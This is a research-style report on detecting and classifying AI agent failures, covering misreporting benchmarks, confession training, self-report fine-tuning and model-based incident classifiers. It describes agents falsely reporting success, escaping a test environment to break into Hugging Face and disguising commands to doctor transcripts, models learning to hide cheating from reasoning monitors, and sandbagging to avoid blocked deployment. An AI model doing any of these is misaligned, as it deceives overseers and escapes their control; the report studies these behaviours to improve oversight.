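*DecepEval* (2026) comes a little closer, by giving agents a reason to mislead. In one cybersecurity task, tool failures kept the agent from reaching the resource it needed. The agent correctly noted that it had no access and had not finished the required independent verification, but its instructions urged it to proceed and report success, and its final conclusion conflicted with what it had noted. More often, agents in the study knew the true state of the work and left out the awkward parts. An agent that reports success because its instructions urge it to is partly obeying,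 so the benchmark shows that incentives can lead agents to misreport knowingly, but it does not show that agents look for opportunities to do so.

The clearest case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) recounts that the agents wrongly believed a scorer would audit their transcripts, and discussed how to doctor the record. They disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors use.

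Here the agents discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, which documents its purpose and shows that they had not learned to hide their intentions from anyone who read that reasoning. Hochberg points out that the incident shows only that agents may try to hide their actions when they expect a check, not that training had selected for concealment. But training could then reinforce whichever attempts succeed.

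### When a penalty hides the failure

Developers can discourage false reports by penalising them in training. If the grader misses some, the penalty also favours false reports that are harder to catch.

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

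Meanwhile, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, although solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would have shown a great improvement while the cheating got worse. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

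OpenAI had seen the same thing in an experiment designed to look for it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that one language model could catch another's cheating by reading its written reasoning, often far more effectively than by watching only its actions. But Hochberg recounts that when training penalised the cheating model for being caught, it eventually stopped revealing its intent but kept cheating.

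Both cases concern the system's written reasoning, not its final report to the user. They matter for classification because that reasoning is the main evidence of whether the system missed an error or noticed it and left it out of the report. After training with a penalty like Google's, an agent that knew it had skipped 12 files could write the same reasoning as one that had lost count.

Hochberg's mathematical model shows when a penalty has this effect. An agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way that is harder to detect, or report that it can't do the task. A successful result is worth 1. Suppose the model subtracts 0.20 for honest work, 0.05 for cheating, and another 0.05 for hiding it. The monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and the agent earns nothing when caught.

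| Action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Honest work on a task the agent can certainly do | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 |
| Hidden cheating | 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60 |
| Open cheating | 1 − 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 |

With these invented numbers, the penalty works on tasks the agent is sure it can do. On an impossible task, it replaces open cheating with hidden cheating unless the monitor catches more than 90% of the hidden cheating. An agent that is unsure whether a task is possible may also cheat on tasks it could do. If there is a 25% chance that a task is impossible, honest work is worth 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, the same as hidden cheating. Above 25%, hidden cheating is worth more.

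Larger penalties don't reliably stop cheating. In one of Hochberg's examples, the penalty would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward, and the developer can't calculate the right amount without knowing how much cheating the monitor misses.

Rewarding honest reports of failure works better in the model, but the developer has to set both the reward and the rate of checking carefully. A reward of 0.70 for reporting "this can't be done" beats the 0.60 from hidden cheating. Without checks, though, agents would also make that report on tasks they could have finished. If the developer checks half of the reports and gives no reward for false ones, a report on a task with an even chance of being impossible earns only 0.525 on average, so hidden cheating earns more again. Checking about a fifth of the reports avoids both problems here. Real developers don't know these values, so they would have to find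 a suitable reward and rate of checking by experiment.

OpenAI has adopted something similar since the July incident. According to Hochberg, the company is extending its graders so that a model can also earn reward by recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. The company also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because a penalty might teach the model to evade the monitors.

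*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that rewards can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning itself. For example, an agent might reason that a keyword search counts as reviewing a file, and then report 40 reviewed files. An analyst who has to choose between "missed" and "concealed" will have trouble classifying this failure, because the agent hasn't exactly overlooked the gap or knowingly lied about it. Baum's argument is based on incentives and doesn't measure how often this happens.

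A fall in detected cheating may therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it has learned to avoid detection. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This may well be real progress. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with one that had no influence on the model. If only the training monitor raises fewer alarms, the model has probably learned to avoid that monitor.

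### Confessions

OpenAI has also tried a method, described in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which a model does its task and is then asked for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the objectives its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

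The argument that this should work starts with a hard programming task. Suppose an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. Training will favour the trick. The model then has to write its confession. Suppose the confession judge accepts a false denial 50% of the time. If it accepts a true admission more often than that, the admission has the higher expected reward.

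In general, honesty earns more reward than lying when the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a lie. The judge can be mediocre as long as this holds. Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this condition to hold. A model that cheated can show exactly how it did so, which is much easier than solving the original problem. And the judge only has to verify the one fault it has been shown, instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

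Keeping the reward for confessing separate from the reward for the task is essential. Suppose the model has already earned 1 for its trick and earns another 1 if the judge accepts its report. If the judge accepts 90% of true admissions and 50% of denials, the model's expected total is 1.9 for admitting the trick and 1.5 for denying it. If an admission cancelled the first reward, the totals would be 0.9 and 1.5, and the model would do better by lying. A developer who used confessions to take back rewards during training would therefore weaken the model's incentive to confess.

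In the file review, the condition should hold easily when the agent admits it left 12 files unopened, because a judge with the log can confirm this at once. It is less certain to hold for "I read the payment code too quickly to be sure", which may be true but can't be confirmed from the log. The condition doesn't help if the agent believes it opened all 40 files.

Barak and colleagues tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to exploit this, for example by putting "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. But the accuracy of the confessions, which the same judge scored, rose to nearly 100%. In one example, the model labelled its sentences with the required counts,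 then reported in its confession that it had not complied.

The researchers also compared confessions before and after training, on tests that differed from the training tasks. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, whereas the untrained model more often wrote that it was unsure. A test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, was an exception. There the model often admitted the failure, which was submitting wrong answers, but not the cause, which was an attempt to stay below a score that would have blocked its deployment.

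Confessions are also limited to the questions on the form, so they may miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to ask about, which written reasoning sometimes reveals. In many of the researchers' tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though those tests were partly about hidden influences on an answer rather than wrongdoing. And because a confession comes after the failure, it can help classify it but doesn't prevent it.

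### Honesty or thoroughness

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted that confession training had made the model more honest, because there seemed to be little dishonesty to remove. The original tests encouraged bad behaviour in the main answer but did not particularly encourage the model to lie about it afterwards, and the model already confessed fairly well without training. OpenAI's analysis of the trained model's bad confessions had found confusion and ambiguity, not intentional omissions. When Marks asked for the same analysis of the untrained model, Wu reported that it had no intentional omissions either.

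If neither version was lying, something else must have caused the improvement. Marks's best guess was that the trained model had become more thorough, or better at writing confessions. The later comparison by Barak and colleagues fits this explanation, since a model that checks its work more carefully would also move from "unsure" to "failed".

Marks first suspected that the model was only learning what the judge that scored it rewarded. Wu replied that the final tests used a different judge, which checked whether the confession described one specific misbehaviour, and Marks withdrew the suggestion. But Wu acknowledged that the training judge tended to score long confessions higher, which could have distorted the results because a longer confession has more sentences that someone could read as an admission. On some tests, the trained model did confess slightly more often to things it had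 not done.

Barak agreed that the tests had not been designed to provoke dishonest confessions and that blatant lies in them were rare. He still thought the confessions had become better and more precise, and wanted to see whether much more training would increase the gains. Wu's strongest reply was the word-count experiment, in which the model learned on its own to fool the judge but still confessed. He added that trying harder to find the right answer is, for most purposes, close to being more honest.

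The word-count experiment can't show how much confession training contributed to the rise to nearly 100%, because OpenAI did not train a comparison model that learned the same trick without confession training. Barak expected such a model's confessions to stay about as accurate as they were at the start. Marks expected them to stay level or even improve, because his group had not seen models become less willing to admit cheating as they learned to cheat. If Marks is right, confession training may account for little of the rise.

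For someone who classifies incidents, a more thorough confession is useful when an agent has lost count of its files, and Wu's point holds there. It protects much less against an agent that has a reason to hide something. Marks's group had tried to train a special output block that would be honest even when the rest of the model's output was not. None of the group's attempts did better than making the model more honest in general and then asking for an honest answer in that block.

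### Self-report fine-tuning

Self-report fine-tuning, a different method, starts with models that do lie. It trains the model on short conversations in which the model answers a factual question, wrongly about half the time, and is then asked whether it told the truth. The model learns to admit its wrong answers and confirm its right ones.

*Spilling the Beans* tested whether this simple training carries over to harder cases. The researchers gave models a hidden objective to pursue alongside the user's task without being caught, then questioned them about it. They measured detection of hidden objectives with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The original model scored 0 because it lied, while the score after training was 0.98. The trained models also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details.

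This is stronger evidence about lying than the confession results, since the original model lied under the same conditions. But it is weaker evidence about ordinary failures, because the models only had to repeat a hidden objective they had read in their instructions. An agent that overlooked a defect doesn't know about it, so it can't report it.

The method also makes the model give more false answers, because it works only if the training examples include false answers. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested GPT-4.1 on factual questions that it normally answers correctly. It got 48% wrong after the training, compared with 9% without it. They conclude that the technique is suitable only for auditing, because no company could sell such a model. An investigator could train a copy of a system and question the copy, but the answers would come from a different model than the one that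 failed.

Chaurasia and colleagues tried to remove the damage by using the model's own mistakes. They asked GPT-4.1 each question ten times, kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time, and trained it to admit the wrong answers it had given. This is the "on-policy" variant, while the original uses wrong answers the model would never produce. The factual error rate fell to 11%, close to normal, but much of the honesty was also lost.

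The difference appeared when the researchers told each model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake. They measured how much more often it confessed to a mistake when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The gap was 48 percentage points for the original method and 5 for the on-policy variant, which did no better than the untrained model. The on-policy variant was also much worse at revealing hidden objectives, even though it had passed the honesty test on questions like those it was trained on.

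They could not find out why, and the results supported neither of two possible explanations. The first was that the model sincerely believes its own mistakes, so confessing to them doesn't teach it to admit a lie. In that case, training on mistakes it rarely made (13% of the time) should have worked better than training on ones it made often (65%), but it didn't. The second was that the model had only learned to disown its own answers, but it rejected wrong answers from elsewhere as often as the other version did, 89% of the time. All of the results come from one model and largely from a single random seed. Feng's retrainings varied widely, so some of the differences could change if someone repeated the training.

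*Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids the damage in another way, by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches on for questioning and off for normal work. Because the main model's weights never change, the training can't make its ordinary answers worse or its ordinary reports more honest. A release manager who reads only the agent's closing message would still need someone to switch the adapter on and question the model.

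## Another model as classifier: incident reports and agent transcripts

A second model can read an agent's work and label the failure, whether or not the agent is honest about it. FaithDetector works this way and found 87% of the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports. But checking a claim against a record is easier for a model than judging the severity of a harm from a news story or finding the step in a long transcript that caused a failure. On some questions about written reports, models now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but even strong models misidentify the step that caused a failure about half the time.

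### Written incident reports

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a form for reporting attacks on AI systems. Three of the researchers filled it in for the same five incidents. Their answers had an average Jaccard index of 0.71, while ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55. The researchers advised using language models only to support human annotators. Five incidents is a very small sample, and the project had begun by mid-2024, so the model tested may have been much weaker than today's.

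The AI Incident Tracker, an MIT project, uses a model to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database because people can't keep up with the volume. In the 2025 version, which Mylius describes, the model summarised the reports on each incident, listed the harms and chose risk categories. In a second request, the model rated the severity of each harm from that list alone. Mylius left the original reports' commentary out of this step because it had led to wrong ratings. In spot checks, roughly 20% of incidents still had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

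In its June 2026 pilot, MIT compared eight models with two people who had backgrounds in AI research, using ten incidents. It used one incident from each of seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. The two people read the same reports and followed the same instructions as the models, and they used no outside knowledge. Each person labelled every incident independently, then the two discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label.

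Four of the models came from Anthropic: Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and the older Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. The others were Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. With the tracker's original prompt, they compared with the experts as follows:

| Taxonomy | Ratings | Measure | Models' agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
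| Severity, for each of 10 types of harm | 100 | Weighted kappa (experts: 0.31) | Several models above the experts |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 | Weighted kappa (experts: 0.56) | Four of the eight below 0 |
| Cause, in three questions | 30 | Exact match | All eight above the experts |
| Domain, 7 categories | 10 | Exact match | Most close to the experts |
| Subdomain, 24 categories | 10 | Exact match | Those below the experts fell short by about one incident |

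Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all did worse than chance on the EU question, where they had to rate the system's risk as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable. The researchers think the models had trouble telling these levels apart. Across all models and prompts, 43% of the mistakes rated the risk too high and 57% too low, so they did not lean strongly in one direction.

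To fix this, the researchers had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their ratings, especially where they differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the experts' agreement score on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, averaging 94% across repeated runs, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

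### Did the models match the experts?

MIT concludes that models classify with "comparable accuracy to the human baseline". The pilot is too weak to establish this, partly because it is small.

Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications after seeing where models had gone wrong on ten incidents, and the researchers then tested the clarifications on the same ten. A prompt tuned this way can improve results on those incidents without improving them on new ones. Picking the best of several prompts also inflates the score. Suppose six prompts are equally good, and each gets 60% of incidents right in the long run. On ten incidents, the best of the six would score about 79% on average if their mistakes were independent. In practice the prompts would tend to fail on the same incidents, so the inflation would be smaller. MIT's researchers acknowledge that they developed the prompts on this sample, and they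 plan to set aside some human-labelled incidents for later checks.

The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers scored the experts against each other but scored the models against the consensus, which is easier to match. If the two experts chose the same risk level for six out of ten incidents, the human baseline would be 60%. If they then settled the other four in discussion, adopting each expert's label twice, each expert would match the consensus on eight. A model that matched it on seven would beat the baseline despite doing worse than either expert.

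More generally, if the consensus always adopts one of the two original labels, the experts' average match with it is halfway between their agreement with each other and 100%. That figure is inflated because the experts' own labels went into the consensus. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* avoids this problem by setting one rater aside, but doing that here would require a third expert.

The experts agreed so rarely on severity that beating their score is weak evidence for the models. Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that beat it most clearly, yet it was the least consistent of the eight when the researchers repeated their requests. The results on cause are the best evidence for the models. All eight beat the experts' score with the original prompt, so tuning can't explain the result, though the uneven comparison might.

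### A larger and fairer comparison

The comparison in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* is fairer because the researchers scored the model against each human annotator separately. GPT-5-mini read 9,705 news articles about incidents and extracted what companies, courts and others had reportedly done in response. It then gave each record up to five of 32 labels, such as "incident investigation" or "denial and defensive-based actions". Two annotators labelled 300 of these records using the same instructions, without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

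| | The two annotators | Model and annotator 1 | Model and annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Jaccard index | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Records with identical labels | 27% | 48% | 55% |
| Pooled kappa | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The pooled Jaccard index adds up the shared labels across all records before dividing, so records with many labels count more. By every measure, the model agreed with each person more than the people agreed with each other.

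The published counts support an even stronger conclusion, that the model assigned nearly all the labels both annotators chose and added very few that neither chose. The counts imply that annotator 1 used 1,083 labels, annotator 2 used 1,265 and the model used 1,100. Both annotators chose the same label 931 times, and the model must have chosen at least 900 of those labels. The model chose at most 31 labels that neither annotator chose.

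This result covers only half of the model's job, because the annotators saw the list of actions that GPT-5-mini had extracted, not the article. If the model had missed a lawsuit, neither annotator could have labelled it. GPT-5-mini had also drafted some of the categories that the researchers later refined, so both the text and the categories may have suited it unusually well.

The researchers used a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the extraction, and no person repeated the check. The model compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others had lost a qualification or an attribution. For example, "the company said it had removed the videos" might become "the company removed the videos", which would present the company's claim as fact.

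Agreement was also poor on some rare labels. For "conflict of interest protections", kappa was 0.17 between the two human annotators and 0.21 between the model and annotator 1. A model can't be shown to be reliable on a label that people apply so differently.

### Three models voting

Some teams use several models and take a vote. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, did this to test a list of security risks from the software-security organisation OWASP, which bases the list on expert opinion. Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 each assigned 6,639 incidents to one of 20 risks or marked them as out of scope. One person then reviewed 1,200 incidents. For each, they chose a label from the text alone, looked at the models' votes and made a final decision.

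The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, and the final label differed on 553 incidents, or 46%. If both figures cover all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least 347 times. The models' votes may have pointed to something the reviewer had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to them. A second reviewer who never saw the votes could have helped distinguish these explanations. Without one, the 46% may understate how often an independent person would reject the models' answer.

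Accuracy varied widely between categories. Precision, the share of incidents assigned to a category that belong there, was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. Precision was only 13% for weaknesses in embeddings, the numerical representations that many systems use to look up text. Lambros and Wilson measured precision only on reports from software-security databases, so these figures may not apply to the news reports in their collection. On a separate set of 46 agent incidents, the classification reproduced only 26% of the existing labels.

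Some of the confusion arises because the categories overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as weaponised abuse of AI, or as a way around safety filters through images and sound. Three models and a person could all read the report correctly and still choose different categories.

Lambros and Wilson also leave unclear how the classifier handled incidents that fit none of the 20 risks. They write in one passage that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents out of scope, and in another that their base classifier never used that option, although about 38% of the human-labelled sample belonged there. The passages may describe different versions of the classifier. A classifier that never uses "out of scope" puts every incident that belongs there in a wrong category, and a vote among models that do the same would not correct the error.

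Voting helps only to the extent that models make different mistakes. In the table below, each of three models gives the right yes-or-no answer on 80% of incidents:

| The models' mistakes | Majority is right | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 1.5% |
| Half of them on incidents that all three get wrong | 87% | 14% |
| All on the same incidents | 80% | 20% |

The majority vote is nearly as accurate in the second row as in the first, but a unanimous vote is much less reliable. An analyst who skipped every unanimous case would miss a mistake in about one of every seven, compared with one in 65 in the first row. Real models are unlikely to behave like those in the first row, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies.

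Lambros and Wilson also tested whether combining models improved their ranking of the 20 risks. Compared with their original classifier, the combination raised the ranking's correlation with the human-labelled one by 0.009 (95% interval −0.032 to 0.050), which is not a detectable gain. The models in this test, which they call "frontier" classifiers, all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models could do better.

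Unreliable labels can still give useful totals if someone has measured their error rates. If a classifier puts 80 incidents in a category with 13% precision, only about ten belong there. If it also finds only half of the incidents that belong, the true total is about 21. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate version of this correction, which includes the uncertainty in each error rate in the result. Even before correction, their classifier's ranking of the risks correlated at 0.918 with the ranking from the reviewer's labels. A security team could reasonably use such a ranking to decide which risks to study, but the label on any one incident might well be wrong.

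### Finding the step that caused a failure

Transcripts of agent runs can be long, and developers want to know which step to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined automated failure attribution, a task in which a model reads the record of a failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible.

Their definition depends on what would have happened otherwise. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, correct what agent i did at step t, and adjust the later steps to follow from the correction. Call the new run τ(i,t). The original action is a decisive error if

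Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the file review, that would be the step where the agent stopped opening files. The false closing message came later, so it would not count as the cause, although an honest message could also have prevented the loss. Someone who wants to know why the company was misled would need a different rule.

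Agent accuracy is the share of failures for which a classifier names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the right step. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because one agent may take many steps. Agent accuracy is useless in a case like the file review, which has only one agent.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Disagreement figures exist only for the uncertain cases, so nobody knows how often another expert would choose the same step. The benchmark therefore shows how far models' answers are from the agreed labels, but not whether models do worse than a person working alone.

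The researchers tried three ways of presenting the transcript to GPT-4o. These are averages over short and long transcripts, with and without the correct answer to the agents' original task:

| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time, until the model reports a mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
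| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole transcript helped the model find the right agent, but it picked the right step less often than random guessing would. Reading one step at a time raised step accuracy to slightly above chance. On the longest transcripts (93 to 130 steps), step accuracy fell to nearly zero with every method.

Zhang and colleagues found two ways to improve these results. When GPT-4o read short transcripts one step at a time, giving it the correct answer to the original task raised step accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5%. On the long transcripts, they combined two methods, using the whole record to choose an agent and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but used nearly nine times as much text as reading the transcript once.

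An approximate location may be enough for an engineer. When the researchers accepted any answer within five steps of the correct one, reading the whole transcript scored 43.1% on the long set. Many individual answers were wrong, but all three methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault, so the totals were more reliable than the individual labels, as with the security incidents.

Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these scores on the same benchmark:

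| Model | Agent, short transcripts | Step, short transcripts | Agent, long transcripts | Step, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

The short transcripts average nine steps and the long ones 29. Judging from the percentages, there were 63 short transcripts and only 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column is a single transcript. The test used only part of the benchmark, so the results can't be compared exactly with GPT-4o's, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. The test did not include models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may score higher still.

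These scores are good enough to give an engineer a starting point, but not to decide the cause without her. In long transcripts, Opus 5 named the wrong step almost two times out of three, though it usually named the right agent.

### Do models know more than they report?

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at this task because they can't identify the faulty step or because they identify it but don't express it. They studied seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, whose internal activity they could inspect.

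Zheng and colleagues first trained probes. A probe takes the numbers that represent a model's internal state at the end of each step, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to produce a score. Training adjusts the weights so that faulty steps get high scores. On a new transcript, the probe's answer is the highest-scoring step. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short transcripts, while the model itself found it in 14.3% when given the best of three prompts. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

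The evidence doesn't fully support that name. The probe learned from transcripts with the faulty step marked, while the prompted model had no such training. The probe may have picked up simple regularities, such as where in a transcript mistakes tend to occur. The researchers could have tested this with a probe that saw only the position of each step, but they report no such control. They also trained probes at two points in every layer of each model and do not explain how they chose which result to publish. If they chose the probe that scored best on the test transcripts, the gap between it and the prompted model is partly luck.

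Their second experiment is more persuasive because it changed the models' own answers. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier text affects its next word. The researchers used labelled transcripts to find heads that concentrated on the faulty step, and separately looked for heads that strongly influenced the answer. On a new transcript, they used a vote among the first group to choose a step, then adjusted the second group to push the model towards naming it, a method they call grafting.

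Grafting gave higher step accuracy than the best prompt for all seven models, on both short and long transcripts. The smallest Qwen model's step accuracy on short transcripts rose from 23.8% to 38.1%. Agent accuracy did not always improve. Grafting requires access to a model's internals, so a company that uses a commercial model through the developer's website or API can't apply it.

The commercial models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short transcripts, compared with 8% to 22% for Zheng and colleagues' small models under the same kind of prompt. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that larger, more capable models have no clear advantage at this task, which is true among the small models but not when they are compared with the commercial ones. A company that can't inspect its classifier would probably gain more from a stronger model than from further work on the prompt.

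### Naming the type of failure

Models are better at naming the type of failure than at locating its cause. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several agents discuss a question over multiple rounds before answering. They used GPT-5.4-nano to label 3,211 failed debates with problems such as "premature consensus". The model first summarised each debate with supporting evidence, then proposed descriptions of what went wrong. The researchers' procedure matched these descriptions to a fixed taxonomy.

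Three people labelled each of 200 failed debates, with an average Jaccard index of 0.82 on broad categories and 0.73 on detailed ones. The automatic labels had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.84 against the final human labels. The model's scores look higher, but the two measures are on different scales. For pooled labels, the conversion is

J = F1 / (2 − F1)

which turns 0.91 and 0.84 into 0.83 and 0.72. The model therefore did about as well as the people, not better. As in the MIT pilot, its target was the settled human labels, while the people had to match each other. The conversion is only approximate here if the researchers averaged the human scores debate by debate.

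The method also had good coverage. Annotators described each failure in their own words before seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they identified matched one of its detailed labels. This check is useful for any taxonomy that a model helped to build, because annotators who see only the model's categories might not notice what is missing.

For a later experiment, the researchers labelled 304 debates for premature consensus twice, using nearly identical definitions. The two runs agreed on only 81.2% of debates, with a kappa of 0.62. A company that counts this failure every month could therefore see changes caused by the classifier rather than its agents.

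### Biases and how to test for them

A classifier that knows a run failed may blame the first mistake it finds, and it will nearly always find one. Pitre and colleagues had a model look for errors in 500 successful debates without telling it the outcome, and it found at least one in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were as common in successful debates as in failed ones, at 35%. An error in a failed transcript is therefore weak evidence of what caused the failure, unless similar errors are rare in successful runs.

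The wording of the request also changed the labels. The model reported communication problems in 34.6% of successful debates but only 18.4% of failed ones. Pitre and colleagues attribute this odd result to their prompts, because the prompt for failed debates assumed a failure, while the prompt for successful debates asked for any error. They therefore interpret only large differences between the two groups, such as the difference in persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep misinterpreting the question even after a correction. It appeared in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

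Hiding the outcome reduces this bias, but it may make the cause harder to find, since GPT-4o did better on Who&When if it knew the correct answer. A classifier could first list every error without knowing the outcome, then see the correct answer and choose from its list. None of these studies tested that combination.

**Confident wording** may also cause errors. In the debates, agents grew more confident even when their answers were wrong, and Pitre and colleagues advise against using confidence alone to decide which agent to trust. Mylius addressed a similar problem in news reports by keeping commentary away from the severity rating. He gives no error rate from before the change, so we can't tell how much it helped.

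One way to reduce the influence of wording is to take it away. Pitre and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a debate would go wrong in the next round. It used how often agents changed their answers, how divided they were and how confident they reported being, but none of their arguments. They compared it with GPT-4.1-mini, which read the arguments, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

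| Failure to predict | Program without the text | GPT-4.1-mini with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| No recovery after a disagreement | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| No recovery after an agent answered "unknown" | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The program had an advantage because it learned from similar debates and could give graded scores, while the model could only answer yes or no. A stronger model might have done better. Still, when the relevant facts can be counted, it makes sense to count them before asking a model for a judgment.

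A classifier may also favour its own work. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications that gave Opus 4.6 the best overall score, perhaps because they suited the way it interprets instructions. In OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 4.8 judged reports by other Claude models and may have accepted some flaws that it shares with them. Neither study measured this effect. A direct test would have models from two companies classify the same failures from both companies' agents, then check whether each model was more lenient towards its own company's agents. Using a different company's model as the judge, as the researchers did for the extracted news statements, is a sensible precaution.

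The best check on a classifier's explanation is to correct the suspected step and run the agent again. Zheng and colleagues cite other work that tests explanations this way. But a single successful rerun proves little, because agents can behave differently each time. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that the same agents tended to interact, but the order of their calls varied, as did their performance and reliability. An engineer would therefore need to repeat the task many times with and without the correction. If the agent succeeded in 17 of 20 runs with the correction and 8 of 20 without it, that would be good evidence that the classifier had found a real cause.

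## Two 2026 investigations that used models to classify models' failures

Investigators can't always rerun a failed agent to test what went wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's agents and, in separate incidents, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. Models helped classify both sets of incidents. Only Anthropic's investigators could rerun the failed systems, and they eventually changed their classification.

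### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. They belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, but the agents had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the findings of three outside investigators: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

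The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions. Some were factual, such as which models took part, and others required classification, such as whether the agents had actively tried to conceal what they did. The questions did not include whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident.

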